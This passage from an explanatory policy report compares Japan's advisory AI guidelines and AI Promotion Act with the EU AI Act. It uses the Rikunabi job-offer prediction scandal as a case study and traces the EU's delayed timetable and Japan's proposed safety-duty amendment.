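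A better test would be to check whether a random sample of companies, including small ones that never deal with a ministry, follows the guidelines. If most complied, Shimpo's case for penalties would be weaker, but Ema's concerns about cost and representation would be more pressing. Small companies would be paying to follow rules they did not feel free to ignore, and the committees that wrote those rules would have more power than their advisory status suggests.

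## How does Japan's approach compare with the EU AI Act?

The EU AI Act legally requires, for some kinds of AI, practices that Japan's ministries only recommend. As an EU regulation, it applies directly in every member state. It has been in force since August 2024, although many of its duties start later. Japan's AI Guidelines for Business are advisory, and its AI Promotion Act is a statute but mostly assigns tasks to the government.

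In Japan, each business judges the risk of its own product, whereas EU legislators did much of the sorting in advance. They used four levels of risk, which the European Commission explains in *AI Act*, its official guide to the law. They banned nine practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition at work, and listed high-risk uses, such as scoring exams, deciding who gets a loan and sorting CVs. Some other systems only have to meet transparency rules, and the Act sets no rules for the rest. A company still has to work out which level its product falls under, because not every AI system in a listed sector is high-risk, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

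Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must check that it meets the Act's requirements, including those on risk management, data quality, documentation and human oversight. Providers of hiring software do this check themselves, without an outside inspector, so the EU also relies on companies' own judgment. But the check is required by law, while the Japanese ministries' checklist is voluntary.

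The EU AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Their providers must write technical documentation and publish a summary of the training data. If training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, the Act presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk", and its provider must also evaluate it and report serious incidents.

Under the EU AI Act, fines for banned practices can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, as Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*. Fines for breaching the high-risk duties can reach €15 million or 3%. Japan's guidelines and its AI Promotion Act contain no fines. Mills also cites a Commission estimate that compliance will add between €23,850 and €40,400 to the cost of certain high-risk systems. This would burden start-ups most, and Ema feared that full governance structures would do the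 same in Japan.

The EU AI Act also applies to companies outside the EU if they put AI on the EU market, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules*. A Tokyo company that sells AI hiring software to an employer in Paris therefore has to comply. Japan can ask foreign companies to cooperate under the AI Promotion Act but cannot penalise them for refusing.

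### The EU's new timetable

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's high-risk rules, partly because the technical standards were not ready. The European standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The Parliament adopted the agreed text of the amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, on 16 June 2026. The law entered into force on 27 July, delaying the high-risk rules six days before they were due to start.

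| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose models, and most of the penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the remaining rules, and fines for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | A ninth ban, on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent or child abuse material; marking of AI-generated content by systems already on the market before August 2026 |
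| 2 December 2027 | Rules for listed high-risk uses, including hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI inside products that EU safety law already covers |

The Commission proposed the Act in 2021, so its rules for hiring software will have taken more than six years to take effect. This supports Ema's premise that statutes are slow. But METI had recommended standards, alongside guidelines, to make up for slow statutes, and the Act's standards were slow too. By October 2026 the standards bodies had published only one of the standards the Act needs, on quality management.

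### The Rikunabi case

In August 2019, the newspaper Nihon Keizai Shimbun revealed that Rikunabi, one of Japan's largest job sites, was selling employers predictions of which students would turn down a job offer. Kudo, Arai and Ema (2020), in *Ethical Issues Regarding the Use of AI Profiling Services for Recruiting*, reconstruct what happened.

Japanese companies recruit each year's graduates all at once, and many students collect several offers. A company whose candidates decline may struggle to replace them, because most other students already have offers. Recruit Career, which runs Rikunabi, launched the prediction service in March 2018. For each client, it compared students who had accepted the company's offer the previous year with those who had declined. It then used personal details and browsing data to give each current candidate a score between 0 and 1. It scored 74,878 people and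 sold the results to 34 companies, including Honda and Toyota.

Recruit Career asked its clients not to use the scores to accept or reject anyone. The buyers most often said they used them to follow up with candidates.

The Act on the Protection of Personal Information requires a company to get people's consent before it passes their personal data to another company. Recruit Career had no valid consent from 7,983 students, partly because its revised privacy policy did not appear on some of the site's screens. It had also treated the service as research and development, so it approved the service internally without proper checks. On 26 August the Personal Information Protection Commission issued a formal recommendation to correct these failures, its first since its creation in 2016. In September the Tokyo Labour Bureau issued guidance under the Employment Security Act, which requires job agencies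 to handle applicants' data properly.

The measures that Kudo and colleagues describe did not include a fine, and Recruit Career had already announced on 5 August that it would close the service. Public anger evidently mattered, and in a later newspaper survey about 40% of students said they would use Rikunabi less. The ministries now rely on this kind of commercial penalty for the AI guidelines. But the newspaper had found the story by noticing that the commission was looking into Recruit Career under a binding law.

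Kudo and colleagues argued that an ethical problem would remain even if the company had met every legal requirement, because it designed the service without considering the interests of the students, the weakest party. They concluded that guidelines on profiling and on technology for personnel decisions had become essential.

If a job site launched the same service in Japan today, this time with everyone's consent, the site would be both developer and provider under the AI Guidelines for Business, and the employers would be business users. Employers that used the scores to help evaluate students should tell the students, leave the judgment to a person and explain it on request. The site and the employers could ignore these recommendations without penalty. A student with a complaint would have to rely on the same two statutes as in 2019, or on another existing law.

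In the EU, the service would probably count as high-risk, even if the job site repeated that its scores did not select anyone. The Act's list covers recruitment as well as selection, and a listed system that profiles individuals is always high-risk. It is harder to say whether the service would count as AI at all, because Kudo and colleagues thought it was probably less sophisticated than machine learning, and a very simple statistical tool may fall outside the EU's definition.

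If the service did count, the site would have to check it against the Act's requirements before selling it. Employers would have to tell students about it, and students could ask for an explanation of a decision that seriously affected them. These duties start only in December 2027. Until then, a student in Paris, like one in Tokyo, must rely mainly on data protection and employment law, although EU data protection law allows heavy fines.

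### Interoperability

Because countries govern AI differently, Ema wants their frameworks to be interoperable, so that a company could use work done under one to satisfy another. She also wants interoperability for Japan's long business-to-business supply chains.

Ema's University of Tokyo project addressed this in its proposal for the 2023 G7 summit. The proposal drew on the project's interviews and on a workshop with researchers, officials, lawyers, companies, and people from the OECD's AI policy observatory and the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings companies and civil society together. It was published at the end of March and set out two basic policies and four activities for international cooperation.

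Ema thinks that nobody can impose standards on others. But because AI systems cross borders, she also thinks that users and society, as well as companies, need frameworks that work together. The late addition of "as far as possible" reconciles these views, since governments could support interoperability without giving up rules that reflect their own values, though they could also use the phrase as an easy excuse for doing little.

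Ema also recommends classifying how people and AI divide the work, with categories suited to each field, as a common basis for international discussion. Engineers already classify driving automation by level, and the University of Tokyo has proposed a set of types for medical AI.

Interoperability is harder to achieve between guidelines and a statute than between two sets of guidelines. A Japanese company can reuse its risk assessment when it prepares documents for the EU, but following the Japanese guidelines gives it no legal credit there. Under the EU AI Act, a company gets a presumption of compliance only by following the EU's harmonised standards. According to the European Parliament briefing, even the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models does not provide that presumption.

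### The Brussels effect webinars

Many Japanese companies will have to follow the EU AI Act whatever Japan decides. This is an example of the "Brussels effect", in which EU rules spread to companies and countries outside the EU because firms want access to its market. Between December 2024 and July 2025, Ema helped run five webinars on how Japanese companies should respond to the Act.

Speakers at the first webinar expected the EU AI Act to have a weaker Brussels effect than the EU's data protection law. Fumiko Kudo, Ema's co-author on the Rikunabi paper, recalled this at the third webinar in March 2025, according to Tokyo College's report. She warned that the rules for general-purpose models could still reach Japanese firms that adapt someone else's model or build AI to order. The economist Toshiya Jitsuzumi added that a company should not ignore the rules just because it only fine-tunes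 a model for use in Japan.

In May 2025, company speakers discussed draft EU guidelines on these rules. A speaker from the electronics company NEC cited Meta's Llama 3 70B, which was trained with about 80% of the computation at which the EU presumes a model poses systemic risk. A Japanese company that retrained the model past that threshold might become responsible for the whole model. Kudo was pleased that the draft at least dealt with fine-tuning, which Japanese experts had asked the EU to clarify.

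Muneki Nemoto of the telecoms company NTT objected to measuring models by computation. By his figures, one newer chip has about six times the computing performance of its predecessor but trains models only about twice as fast. The threshold could therefore cover more and more models even if it stays the same. This is an example of the time lag that worries Ema. However, the Act lets the Commission adjust the threshold without a new statute, much as Fumio Shimpo proposed for technical standards in Japan.

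Yoichi Iida of the communications ministry said he personally found much of the EU AI Act excessive, according to Tokyo College's account of the May event. He also doubted that the Act was interoperable with the Hiroshima AI Process, and suspected that the parties understood interoperability differently. In March, Akiko Murakami, the head of Japan's AI Safety Institute, said Japan was bad at making rules but good at following them.

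Ema moderated both panels, and her recorded remarks are brief. In March she stressed that Japan should take part in making the rules. In May she urged companies to respond to the EU's consultation, which was open to anyone, and said that such exchanges should continue while Japan was enacting its own AI law. The reports of the two events do not include her opinion of that law or her view on whether the EU AI Act is too strict.

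### Japan's own AI law

In February 2024, a group of politicians in Japan's governing Liberal Democratic Party published a draft law that would have put binding duties on developers of the most powerful AI models. The government was more cautious and set up a study group under the AI Strategy Council that July. The council and the study group issued a joint interim report in February 2025. Ema was one of the council's eight members but did not sit on the study group, and the report does not attribute views to individuals.

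The interim report cites a survey of about 1,000 people in each of 17 countries. Only 13% of Japanese respondents thought current rules made AI safe to use, the lowest share of any country. 77% thought AI needed regulation, around the middle of the range. These answers give little support to the idea that Japan has soft law because its people are unusually relaxed about AI.

The council and study group nevertheless recommended regulating by law only where voluntary effort could not be expected to work. They thought a legal duty could have some effect even without a penalty. Like the AI Strategy Team in 2024, they worried that strict rules would make companies timid. But they wanted a law that would let the government ask companies at home and abroad for information.

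A table in the interim report matches AI risks with existing laws. For biased hiring decisions, it lists labour, privacy and anti-discrimination laws, among others. The only risk with no law listed is humans losing control of artificial general intelligence.

Japan's parliament passed the AI Promotion Act on 28 May 2025, and it came fully into force that September. The Act created the AI Strategic Headquarters, which the prime minister chairs, and requires the government to draw up a basic plan for AI. It also provides for guidelines in line with international norms, and the government issued these guidelines in December 2025. Japanese Law Translation's *Outline of the Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization* says that businesses "shall cooperate" with government measures. Under Article 16, the government can investigate cases in which AI has infringed people's rights,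 and then give guidance or advice.

The Japanese government promised in July 2026 to review its AI Act. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi said in a statement on her office's website that the review is meant to let officials evaluate high-performance AI. A seven-member working group began meeting in October. Ema is not a member, according to 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案* (2026), a news report on the group's first draft.

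The working group's outline of 18 November gives as a reason for change that some companies had refused to cooperate with government investigations under Article 16, 日本時事新聞 reported. These refusals weaken the claim that companies treat official requests in Japan as binding, though the outline does not name the companies and they may be foreign.

The working group proposed a legal duty for providers of highly capable AI to take safety measures and report serious harm. The government could recommend further measures and then order them. The group called its penalties "indirect" because they would punish a company for defying the government's requests or orders, rather than for the original safety failure. The rules would cover foreign services if enough people in Japan used them. The outline does not set a capability threshold or the size of the penalties.

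By the end of November the government had settled the outline of an amendment with safety duties, incident reporting and penalties, according to a Kyodo report carried by Sina. Parliament has not yet passed it.

Companies that spoke to the working group shared Ema's concern about incompatible demands. Anthropic's Japanese arm called voluntary efforts by AI developers insufficient and supported binding rules for the most advanced models. It wanted one evaluation and one report to be valid in every country, and suggested counting HAIP reports towards any legal duty to report. Google warned against rigid rules and asked Japan not to impose pre-release duties.

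The proposed duties would apply to AI that could cause serious disruption by helping with cyberattacks or terrorism, or by behaving unexpectedly. Other AI would stay under existing laws and guidelines, so a service like Rikunabi's would face no new duties in Japan even after the amendment.
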